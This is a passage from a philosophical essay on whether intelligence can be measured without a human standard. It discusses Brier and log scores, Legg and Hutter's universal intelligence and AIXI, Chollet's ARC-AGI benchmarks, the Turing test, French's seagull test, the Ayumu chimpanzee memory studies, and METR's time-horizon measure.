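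But the rule doesn't determine which questions to ask. If we leave out the flood, the bold forecaster wins, 0.01 to 0.16. If we include the flood and add two more days of equally good rain forecasts, he still wins, about 0.14 to 0.16. Someone has to decide whether a flood is one question among six or matters more than a month of drizzle. A third forecaster could beat both by predicting every morning that the sun will rise. Stich doubted that people should value true beliefs for their own sake, but even someone who disagrees with him won't value every truth equally.

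People also have to choose how severely to punish a confident mistake. The logarithmic score is another rule that rewards honesty. Its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If there are six days of rain forecasts like those above, and the bold forecaster gives the flood only 1 percent, his penalty is still lower on the Brier score, at 0.149 against 0.16. But it is higher on the logarithmic score, at 0.75 against 0.51, because that score penalizes mistaken near-certainty much more heavily. Both rules reward honesty, so a preference for honesty isn't enough to choose between them.

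### Every goal at once

Accurate prediction is only part of cognition. A honeybee, for example, also has to find its way home. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed a measure that also covers action. They informally define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To avoid choosing one goal, they include every goal for which a computer could score the agent's success.

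Legg and Hutter's method resembles training a dog. We can't explain to a dog what we want, so we give it treats when it does the right thing, and it has to work out the rest. In their framework, an agent acts in an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and gets a reward if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one, but a good agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess. The environment determines what earns a reward, so the full collection includes one environment that rewards winning at chess and another that rewards losing.

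The measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in *E*.

- π is the agent. Mathematically it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, which gives a probability for each observation and reward after any history.
- *E* is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
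- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Kolmogorov complexity measures how much pattern something has. A short program can print a trillion zeros, but printing a trillion random digits will almost certainly need a program about as long as the digits. Simple environments therefore get most of the weight.

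Legg and Hutter show that the measure ranks some simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion, would score very low because it can only play chess. A crude program that remembers which actions have earned rewards would score higher. The measure doesn't automatically favour people. Legg and Hutter suspect that humans might not score much higher than some learning programs, because so much of the brain is specialised for our own senses.

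The measure also had to account for when rewards arrive. Suppose one agent quickly learns to earn 0.9 in every round. Another spends 80 rounds exploring, earning only 0.2 in each, and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent is ahead by 90 to 36, but the second overtakes it after round 640. Which is better depends on how long we are prepared to wait. Legg and Hutter didn't want to set a deadline, so they capped the total reward and let the rewards in each environment determine how much early success counts.

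### A perfect agent that nobody can build

AIXI, an agent Hutter described before the measure existed, has the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen so far, giving more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward across them.

Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate *K* for every environment. To be sure we had found the shortest program, we would have to know what all the shorter ones do. Some of them run forever, and no general method can identify which ones.

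In an online post that called artificial general intelligence useless, the author argued that there is probably no such thing as *the* definition of intelligence, since people who agree about who is fairly bright will disagree endlessly about who is brightest. A commenter offered AIXI as a counterexample, saying that it defines an intelligent agent without any "anthropomorphic baggage", so nobody needs to measure machines by human standards. The author replied that if we can't use a definition to get an intelligent agent, we don't have a definition.

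The commenter answered that when an exact sum would take infinitely long, engineers approximate it rather than give up. Programmers have already built rough approximations of AIXI that show some intelligent behaviour. The author replied that a parrot can learn simple language tasks too, but nobody would build a language system out of parrots.

The commenter was right on the narrow question of whether AIXI provides a definition. Legg and Hutter use randomness as an example. We can define a random sequence as one that no short program can produce, even though no test could prove that a sequence meets the definition. If we defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could design a sequence with a regular pattern that passed them all.

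The author has a stronger case on whether the definition helps anyone compare real agents. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that turning it into a practical test isn't straightforward. A computer can get ever closer to an agent's true score, but we may never know how close it is. Some related measures are easier to use. The C-Test, by the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo, replaces *K* with a kind of complexity that can be calculated because it also counts how long a program takes to run. People who take the test continue sequences such as *a, d, g, j*, where the answer is *m*. But a test like this measures only how well an agent predicts patterns, not how well it acts on the world.

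The author might have done better to attack another part of the commenter's claim, that AIXI is the most intelligent *unbiased* agent possible.

### Who sets the weights?

Suppose there are only two environments. Agent A earns 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second, while agent B earns 0.4 and 0.8. If the shortest descriptions of the environments are two bits and four bits long, their weights are 1/4 and 1/16, and A wins:

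A: 0.9/4 + 0.2/16 = 0.2375
B: 0.4/4 + 0.8/16 = 0.15

If we swap the weights, B wins:

A: 0.9/16 + 0.2/4 = 0.10625
B: 0.4/16 + 0.8/4 = 0.225

A scores higher than B whenever the first environment has more than 1.2 times the weight of the second. Each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight. If the two descriptions are equally long, B scores higher, but if the second is one bit longer, A does, even though neither agent has changed.

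The length of a program depends on the language we write it in. In a language with a built-in command for chess, we could describe a chess environment in a few bits, while in another we would have to spell out the rules. Legg and Hutter call the language the "reference machine". They point out that changing it can't add more than a fixed number of bits to any program, because we can always put a translator at the front. Those extra bits matter little when we are measuring very complex things, but a 20-bit translator could change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

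Legg and Hutter admit that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent under their measure, though they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines are simple. In the same list of properties, they still call the measure objective and "in no way anthropocentric".

Eight years later, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how serious the problem was, using a slightly different version of the measure with scores between 0 and 1. An AIXI built for one reference machine takes some first action, and there is an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever after that action and 1 forever after any other. We can choose weights that give this environment 99 percent of the total and divide the rest among all the others. The supposedly perfect agent then scores at most 0.01, while any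 agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

They also proved that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some choice of weights gives it a score as close to the maximum as we like. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective", and that AIXI is perfect only relative to a reference machine.

These weights are obviously rigged, and Leike and Hutter call the machines behind them unnatural. But it is hard to say what would make a machine natural. An earlier attempt to identify the simplest machine by how easily different machines could simulate one another had no solution. We could require every machine to have a short translation into some standard one, but then somebody has to choose the standard. "Entirely subjective" may still be too strong as a description of practice. If two agents ranked in the same order under every language that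 programmers actually use, we would have good reason to trust the ranking. But the rankings would agree because we had rejected the strange languages ourselves.

We could avoid weighting environments by calling one agent better than another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that on this definition, no agent is better than any other. For any two agents that behave differently, we can find the first moment when they would choose differently and describe an environment that rewards either choice forever and never rewards the other. Each agent therefore does better than the other in some environment.

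Equal weights don't work either. In their 1997 no-free-lunch theorems, David Wolpert and William Macready proved that any two methods of searching for the best solution do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. To illustrate the idea with predictions, suppose two programs watch a sequence of three digits, each 0 or 1, and try to guess the second and third. One always guesses that the previous digit will repeat, and the other always guesses that it will change. The first gets both guesses right on 000, and the second gets both right on 010. Over all eight possible sequences, each program gets exactly half its guesses right.

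Some critics have concluded from the no-free-lunch theorems that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply correctly that the theorems don't apply to their measure, because it doesn't weight all environments equally. The theorems also don't show that all ways of thinking are equally good in our world, because it has regularities that most possible worlds lack. They do show that any general ranking of ways of thinking has to favour some problems over others. Legg and Hutter's measure is exempt only because of its weights, so they still need to justify those weights.

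Their reason is Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. After 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter chose the weights so that agents that use the razor correctly would score higher on average. Their evidence that using it is intelligent is that 10 is the correct answer on intelligence tests. So a human opinion about good reasoning, based partly on tests written by and for people, helps justify a measure that is supposed to be independent of humans.

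*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. There is good reason to doubt the appeal, because although the razor may help someone choose between two explanations of the same evidence, it doesn't follow that doing well in a simpler environment is more important. For example, guessing coin flips is much simpler than running a hospital, but few people would give it more weight when judging intelligence.

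### Starting from human tasks

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, concluded that looking for an absolute scale of intelligence was a mistake. Any measure needs a range of tasks, he argued, and the value of one range over another is "entirely subjective". He thought the only range we can now assess meaningfully is the one that matters to people, so a human frame of reference was "not only legitimate" but necessary.

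He compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who are good at running also tend to be good at swimming and throwing, so it makes sense to talk about general fitness. But even the fittest person would die on Venus. Human thinking is specialised in the same way. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when researchers ask for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule.

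Chollet wanted people to determine the tasks and serve as the benchmark, but he wanted objective scoring, rather than human opinion, to decide who is intelligent. He criticised the Turing test, in which a machine passes if judges can't tell it from a person, for relying on unreliable judges with no clear definition of what they are looking for. He also accepted that machines could exceed human intelligence, and that very different kinds of intelligence could exist and be valuable.

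Chollet's argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. It shows that a measure needs some range of tasks, but the range doesn't have to be human. A biologist could test how quickly bees learn the way to new flowers. She would have chosen the task, but she wouldn't need to compare the bees with humans. Human tasks are the sensible choice for comparing machines with people, which was Chollet's aim.

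Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how different the new tasks are from the old ones. Skill alone is not enough, because programmers can produce it by writing the answers into a program or by giving it so many examples that it rarely meets anything new. A fair comparison also requires those being tested to start with similar knowledge. Chollet took his list of this knowledge from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology which holds that babies are born with basic expectations about objects, agents with goals, small numbers, and shapes and space. Other primates seem to share most of these expectations, so even this part of the test isn't exclusively human.

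Chollet turned these ideas into a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. ARC Prize, a foundation he co-founded, has since produced two more versions. The foundation's paper on the latest, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes simple video games without instructions, so players have to discover both the rules and the aim. The games contain no letters or numerals and avoid conventions such as green for "go".

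Human performance enters the test first through the selection of games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered only those that at least two people had completed. The foundation can therefore say that humans solve 100 percent of the games, even though as many as eight of the ten testers may have failed any one of them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the aim for every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". Someone who wanted the opposite result could ask test-takers to multiply ten-digit numbers.

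Human performance also sets the scale. A machine's score for a level is (*h*/*a*)², where *h* is the number of moves a fairly efficient human player needed to finish the level and *a* is the number the machine needed. The bonus for beating the human is limited. If the human took 10 moves, a machine that takes 20 gets 25 percent, and one that takes 100 gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more than early ones. Computing time between moves doesn't affect the score. If the designers had left out the square or penalized computing time, the same machines might have ranked differently.

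When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5 percent. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the "Standard" harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and controls what the model retains between moves. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The "Provider Adapter" harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. With it, Astra scored 99.9 percent. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter even when the testers set its reasoning effort to "none".

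OpenAI had complained about the earlier set-up in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). A person playing the game remembers what she was thinking a moment ago, so it may seem unfair to deny a machine that memory. But ARC Prize wants to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Standard harness does that. So we have to decide what counts as part of the agent before we can say how intelligent it is. Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't settle this either, because π could stand for the model alone or for the model with its memory software.

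Another objection to the ARC tests is that they measure a talent for one kind of puzzle. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises it but finds the usual answer reasonable: the puzzles are varied and people find them easy, so a machine that fails them has a real gap in its abilities. The answer is weaker when a machine passes, because it could have practised on thousands of similar puzzles. ARC Prize believes this happened with the first two versions. One Google model used the tests' own numbering of the colours in its reasoning, although nobody had mentioned the numbering or the name of the test. The third version keeps most of its games private to prevent such practice.

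### What people still choose

None of these definitions makes the result depend on anyone's approval. Once people have picked the questions and the scoring rule, a forecaster's Brier score depends only on the forecasts and the outcomes. But every definition requires people to make choices before the scoring starts, and different choices can reverse the result. For forecasts, they choose the questions and how much each one counts. For Legg and Hutter's measure, they choose the language that determines the weights. Chollet's approach requires the most choices, including the tasks, the starting knowledge and the level of human performance that earns full marks.

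Only Chollet's definition requires the standard itself to include facts about human beings. If bees could give probabilities, people could calculate their Brier scores with the same arithmetic, using only questions that matter to bees. People would choose that standard without being the model for it, as with the pocket calculator.

These choices matter less when one thinker is better at everything on the list. If a third agent, C, earns 0.95 in the first environment and 0.85 in the second, it beats both A and B whatever the weights are. Leike and Hutter's proof rules out such a winner across all computable environments, but a hospital choosing between two diagnostic programs only has to compare them on the illnesses its patients are likely to have. If one program is better at diagnosing all of them, the hospital doesn't have to decide which illness matters most.

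## What goes wrong when other minds are measured against human ones?

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) made people the model for thinking machines and also gave the main objection to doing so. He proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong just as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version now called the Turing test, the machine only has to pass as a person.

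Turing worried that the imitation game might put the machine at an unfair disadvantage. A man pretending to be a machine would do very badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away, but nobody would conclude that he couldn't think. Likewise, a machine might lose the game because its way of thinking is very different from a person's. Turing thought this objection was very strong, and replied only that we wouldn't need to worry about it if a machine could play the game well anyway.

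On this reply, passing the test is good evidence that a machine thinks, but failing doesn't show that it can't. That is a fair defence of the test, but the game still rewards a machine for hiding what it does best. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and after about 30 seconds gets the answer 105,621 instead of 105,721. Whether or not Turing intended the mistake, a machine that gave the right answer instantly would have been easier to identify as a machine.

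### A test that only seagulls can pass

French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, imagined a Nordic island where seagulls are the only flying animals anyone knows. Two philosophers there try to define flight. They reject moving through the air as a definition, because a thrown pebble does that, and they reject having wings and feathers, because penguins have both. So they agree on a test in which they watch a seagull on one radar screen and a supposed flying machine on another. If they can never tell which is which, they certify that the machine can fly.

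The test correctly rules out bullets and soap bubbles, but it also rules out helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds. Probably only seagulls would pass, and perhaps only seagulls from that island. The philosophers can say, as Turing did about his own test, that they never claimed a machine had to pass in order to fly. But an islander can't use their test to find out whether a helicopter could take her to the mainland.

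French agreed with Turing that a machine that passed his test would be intelligent, but he thought that only something that had experienced the world as people do could pass. An interrogator could ask both candidates to rate "Flugly", from 0 to 10, as a name for a child's teddy bear and then as a name for a glamorous film star. She would have asked a group of people the same questions the day before, and would pick as the human whichever candidate came closer to their average. Banning trick questions wouldn't help the machine, because ordinary requests, such as rating dry leaves as hiding places, depend on the same unconscious associations. Even a person whose eyes were on their knees would fail the test, because they would have different associations with crawling and long trousers, though nobody thinks the position of someone's eyes has much to do with their intelligence.

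Ten years later, French (2000) still called the standard test "too hard and too anthropocentric" for any machine that wasn't a copy of a human being. The claim that it is too hard has not held up well. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which contains many of the associations French had in mind. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that interrogators in five-minute conversations picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when the model was told to play a particular kind of person, but only 36 percent of the time without those instructions.

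These conversations were much less probing than the test French described. But they support the second half of his complaint, because the model acted more like a person in one set of conversations than in the other but was not twice as intelligent.

French wanted a test that allowed for degrees of intelligence. He ranked spiders below sparrows, sparrows below dogs, and dogs below monkeys, children and adults. This order is hard to defend in detail. In an essay discussed in The New Atlantis, the writer Kevin Kelly asks how we would rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla. Dogs respond to people's tone of voice and gestures in ways that chimpanzees can't, but many birds use tools far better than dogs do.

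It is also hard to decide which abilities should count. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, say we wouldn't call a pigeon intelligent for finding its way home from more than 100 kilometres away, because nearly all pigeons can do this. They apply the same rule to people, whom we don't call intelligent for learning to walk. But nearly all children also learn to speak, and language is one of the first things people mention when explaining what makes humans intelligent. If we exclude abilities that come naturally to a species, we should also exclude much of what we admire in humans.

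### Ayumu and the students

People sometimes seem to lose to animals at tasks we think of as intellectual. *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) reported that a young chimpanzee called Ayumu remembered numbers better than university students did. Inoue and Matsuzawa had taught three chimpanzee mothers and their young to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen, starting when the young were four years old.

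In the main test, five numerals, such as 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, appeared in random places on a screen before white squares covered them. The chimpanzee or student then had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. A random guess would be right once in 120 tries. The numerals stayed visible for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds. The shortest of these is roughly how long a person takes to move their eyes, so it left no time to look around the screen.

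The nine students got worse as the time got shorter, and at 210 milliseconds they were right on about 40 percent of trials. Ayumu's mother, Ai, did worse than the average student. But Ayumu did about equally well at all three durations, and was right on about 79 percent of trials at the shortest. New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) quotes people who had watched him online and concluded that they were more stupid than a chimp.

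Ayumu had practised much more than the students. According to Cogsci.nl, the chimpanzees had four sessions a day, five or six days a week. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) gave two people practice at the task, and their accuracy then matched Ayumu's. In *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, Collins retracts an earlier post that had said chimpanzees were better at the task. He quotes Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson, who had complained in *Science* that only the chimpanzee had practised. Two students in their experiment scored 46 and 38 percent at the start, much like the students in 2007, but both scored above 90 percent after training.

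Matsuzawa could hardly believe that scientists would go to the trouble of training people to beat a chimpanzee. But without the training, nobody could have told whether Ayumu had a better memory or had just had more practice. The later experiments don't prove that people have better memories than chimpanzees either, because they involved very few people and Ayumu was only the best of three young chimpanzees.

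It isn't even clear what equal practice would be, because the students had known their numbers since early childhood, while Ayumu had to learn them for the experiment. Matching hours with the touch screen would probably give different results from matching years with numerals. The ranking also depends on whether speed or accuracy is scored. The young chimpanzees were faster, but when the students could look at the numerals for as long as they liked, they made fewer mistakes than the chimpanzees, sometimes taking more than seven seconds.

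### An exaggerated picture of people

People's accuracy at remembering five numbers can fairly be put at 40 percent for beginners or more than 90 percent after training. A scientist who wants to show that an animal falls short of "human" memory can choose the higher figure without saying so, or imagine an even higher one.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks scientists often make a mistake like this, which he calls "anthropofabulation". They take humans as the standard and make things up about how good humans are. His main example is research on whether animals understand what others see and think. Suppose a chimpanzee takes a piece of food only when a stronger rival can't see it. A sceptic may say that the chimpanzee doesn't understand seeing, and has only learnt that rivals go for food when their eyes point towards it. Buckner replies that people also rely on simple cues like this. A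 driver at a junction watches which way the other drivers are facing, and usually pulls out without forming a theory of what is in their minds.

Psychologists have long had a rule against the opposite mistake. Morgan's Canon, named after the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan, is the rule that they should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental ability if a lower one would do. Buckner adds a rule from Hume, that we should explain the same behaviour in the same way in people and animals. Under both rules, the sceptic can explain the chimpanzee's behaviour by a simple cue, as long as she is willing to say the same about the driver.

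This doesn't show that chimpanzees understand minds as well as people do. A driver can also explain afterwards what the other driver must have been thinking, and no chimpanzee has done that. But to measure this difference, we have to compare what chimpanzees do with what people actually do, including what people do badly. Similarly, a machine that gets the Linda problem wrong makes the same mistake as most of the undergraduates did.

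### Failing a test without lacking the ability

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf have found two related mistakes in how researchers test language models. One is to assume that a model that fails a test must lack the ability the test is meant to measure. We don't usually assume this about people. If a student who knows French fails an oral exam because the room is too noisy, we blame the noise. Cohen used this distinction between competence and performance to defend human reasoning, and Millière and Rathkopf apply it to machines.

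We can test whether a language model has learnt English grammar by asking it which of two sentences is grammatical, or by checking which one it assigns a higher probability. Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy found in 2023 that models often do worse when asked directly. Answering requires understanding the question as well as knowing the grammar. Similarly, a four-year-old might say "the dogs are barking" correctly without knowing what "grammatical" means.

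Another case from that period is almost the reverse of Ayumu's. Researchers had found that language models were worse than people at handling sentences with clauses nested inside one another, such as "The actor that the boys near the windows admire laughs." But the people had received instructions and training that the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at DeepMind, gave large models a short prompt containing less information than the human training, they did better than the people had.

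Someone could use this defense of machines to excuse any failure by blaming the test. A claim that the model has the ability should therefore come with a revised test that the model passes and that doesn't give away the answer. Lampinen's prompt may have given too much away by teaching the models something new, but the training may have taught the people something new too.

The other mistake Millière and Rathkopf describe is to dismiss an ability because the machine does the task in an unfamiliar way. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a small neural network that had learnt to do clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 is 2 because the numbers start again after 12. Their clock had 113 numbers instead of 12. The network represented numbers as rotations and combined them with formulas from trigonometry. Hardly anyone adds this way, but the method also worked for pairs of numbers that the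 network had never seen during training. Its use of trigonometry is therefore no reason to say it couldn't add, though there would have been good reason to say so if it had only memorised its training examples.

### One line from subhuman to superhuman

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that people and machines can't be ranked on a single line, though the usual vocabulary of AI implies that they can. Like Legg and Hutter, they think of general intelligence as success at many goals in many environments. People are good at achieving some of these goals and hopeless at others. It would be unfair to call us stupid because we can't detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads.

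Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and suggest that AI is "strange", because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. A system is outwardly familiar if it acts like us, and inwardly familiar if it does so through similar mental processes. Turing's imitation game tests only outward familiarity. Chilson and Schwitzgebel admit that "familiar" and "strange" both take humans as the reference point, but they think it is better to say so than to present a human scale as objective.

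Does it matter that there is no single line? That depends on how closely different abilities go together. Suppose two systems are evenly matched at each of ten abilities, and being good at one makes no difference to being good at another. The chance that either system beats the other at all ten is

2 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/512.

If the ten abilities always rose and fell together, a system that was better at one would be better at all of them, and a single number could rank the systems.

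People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which is why an IQ score can be informative. Researchers have looked for a similar pattern in AI systems. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, object that correlated scores don't prove that a single general ability causes them. That is true, but a ranking requires only that the abilities go together in whatever we are ranking, regardless of the cause. The main problem is using a pattern found in people to judge other minds, in which the same abilities may not go together.

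A high IQ score doesn't show that a language model has the other abilities that a person with that score would probably have. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that we also can't infer from a failure that a system lacks other abilities. For example, researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no change, yet an image classifier gives it a completely wrong label. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that classifiers were responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people can't see, although critics have taken the errors as proof that classifiers understand nothing. People fall for optical illusions too, and we don't conclude from this that they lack general intelligence.

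Strange mistakes still matter. A hospital that uses a classifier to read scans needs to know about them, however intelligent the classifier is. They may be harder to prevent than human mistakes because doctors won't expect them.

The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, gives a practical reason to stop ranking intelligence along a single line. A chatbot that already knows far more facts than any person would have to get worse at some things to match a normal human exactly. People who expect AI to become just like us before it becomes dangerous or superhuman might therefore wait for a stage that never comes.

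### Changing the standard after a machine meets it

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also complain that the human standard keeps changing. People once thought of chess as a peak of human intellect, but stopped thinking so once machines mastered it. In *The AI effect today*, Krašovec (2025) examines this habit of denying that AI is intelligent even when it does something that seemed to require intelligence.

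Krašovec's main example is AlphaGo, a program that in 2016 beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best go players. Go has too many possible positions for a computer to search them all, and before the match many people thought winning would take something like artistic intuition. Afterwards, critics described go as a narrow puzzle with fixed rules. One of them, Kate Crawford, explained AlphaGo's surprising moves as statistical analysis on a huge scale. Krašovec replies that this may be accurate but doesn't show that AlphaGo was unintelligent, since Lee's moves came from billions of neurons firing and nobody thinks that makes him unintelligent.

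Krašovec thinks people deny that AI is intelligent because they experience their own intelligence as self-awareness. They feel that an intelligent machine would have to be self-aware, and since they are sure AI isn't, they conclude that it can't be intelligent. He contrasts this with the reaction to ELIZA, a simple program from 1966 that imitated a psychotherapist. Many users credited it with feelings and understanding. He thinks both reactions, though opposite, come from using human intelligence as the measure of all intelligence.

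This explanation is plausible, but Krašovec supports it with quotations from critics and a theory of consciousness, not with an experiment. His examples also don't show that anyone changed their mind. The people who said before 2016 that go needed intuition were mostly not the people who later called it a narrow puzzle, and the later critics may never have thought go was a good test of intelligence.

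Even people who did change their minds may have had a good reason. Someone who plays go brilliantly can usually hold a conversation and plan a holiday, so skill at go is a sign of other abilities in people. AlphaGo could do neither, so it was reasonable to conclude that skill at go is a less reliable sign than people had thought. It would be unreasonable to discount a skill in this way after every success, without ever saying in advance what would count. Critics could avoid the suspicion by naming, before a machine can do them, the tasks that would change their minds.

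### A ruler marked in human working time

When James Watt sold steam engines in the eighteenth century, he described their power in horses because many of his customers used horses to drive their machinery. A brewer could then tell how many horses an engine could replace, and nobody thought a better engine would be more like a horse. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, makes a similar comparison with people. It measures how long skilled people take to do various tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length of task that a model completes half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon.

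METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. If a task takes a person time *t*, the model's chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *h* is the time horizon and *k* is how sharply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In March, METR corrected its method in a way that lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent.

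A longer horizon doesn't always make a model more useful. Suppose model A has a horizon of 60 minutes and a *k* of 1, while model B has a horizon of 50 minutes and a *k* of 2. A can handle longer tasks at a 50 percent success rate. But someone who needs the model to succeed 80 percent of the time can trust A only with tasks of up to 15 minutes, and B with tasks of up to 25.

The choice of tasks matters even more. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers by hand takes 10,000 small multiplications. At two seconds each, these would take a person more than five and a half hours, before adding up the results. On a test of such problems, an ordinary computer from the 1960s would have had a time horizon of many hours. METR's tasks are much more varied, but its results still apply only to those kinds of task, so a model can't necessarily do everything a person could do in the same time.

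Human working times also limit how long a horizon METR can measure. To measure a horizon of 100 hours, it would need many tasks that take skilled people about that long. In May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR could measure longer horizons by adding longer tasks, though paying people to do them would be expensive. The method can't include tasks that no person can finish, because they have no human working time.

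Some people compare machines with humans because their question is about human work. A worker who fears losing her job wants to know whether a machine can do what she does, and calling the comparison anthropocentric doesn't address her concern. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed measuring progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that this definition reflects a choice about what to value, since it leaves out unpaid work, such as raising one's own children.

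Nilsson's fraction can also change while the machines stay the same. Pothos and Widdows note that agriculture employed 41 percent of American workers in 1900 and 2 percent in 2000. Over that century, the score of machines that could do all farm work and nothing else would have fallen by the same amount. The fraction is therefore a poor measure of intelligence, but it may still answer the worker's question well.

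### Why start with humans at all?

Humans are also the clearest example of general intelligence we have. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises a 2026 commentary in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, who argue that current AI systems already have general intelligence. They say general intelligence has no exact threshold, but we can still recognise clear cases. Humans have it, and a pocket calculator doesn't, although it is much better at arithmetic. They also want us to hold machines to no higher a standard than we hold one another.

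It is sensible to start with a clear case. French's islanders were right that seagulls can fly, and they went wrong only when they let nothing else count as flying. Chen and his colleagues have some trouble with the same step from a clear case to a general standard. They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but later say that requiring a body is anthropocentric. One commenter, Daniel Story, found this puzzling because their own definition was already anthropocentric.

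Another commenter, the philosopher Tim Maudlin, thought that what we know about humans should count for more. He argued that we first understand intelligence from what we do ourselves, and that we have reason to attribute it to others when they seem to be doing something similar in a similar way. A glance is normally enough to tell that the fruit in a shop grew on a plant, but it wouldn't be if we knew that many people had been working hard to make convincing imitations. For the same reason, he thought that behaviour that would show intelligence in a person may not show it in a computer.

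Maudlin is right that how a system works is relevant evidence. If we learnt that a student had copied her essay, we would treat it as weaker evidence of her ability, because copying won't help her with a new question. But not every unfamiliar method has this weakness. The network that adds by trigonometry can handle new sums. Maudlin would probably not be satisfied, because he thinks a look-up table like Block's would still be unintelligent. The disagreement is then about what "intelligence" means, which doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the next answer will be right.

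The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued, more ambitiously, that there is a limit to how strange a mind could be. Suppose you and a friend are watching a kind of sailing boat called a ketch, and he calls it a yawl, which is a slightly different kind. He may have misjudged the boat, or he may use the word "yawl" for what you call a ketch. To work out either what he means or what he believes, you have to assume something about the other. If the boat is close and his eyesight is good, you will probably decide that he uses the word differently.

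Davidson thought that all interpretation works like this. To understand anyone, we have to assume that most of their beliefs are true and that they reason fairly consistently, by our own standards. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. If we couldn't interpret a creature as largely rational, we would have no reason to think it had beliefs at all. So we could recognise a mind that disagreed with us about many things, but not one that disagreed about nearly everything.

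Stich accepted that we can't describe very alien states of mind as beliefs, but he thought this showed only how parochial the word "belief" is. Something could process information very effectively even if we couldn't say what it believed. Davidson held that only creatures with language have beliefs, so on his view Ayumu had no beliefs about where the numbers were. Yet the states that guided Ayumu's hand, whatever we call them, were accurate about 79 percent of the time. Davidson's argument is therefore much more convincing about creatures we might talk to than about cognition in general.

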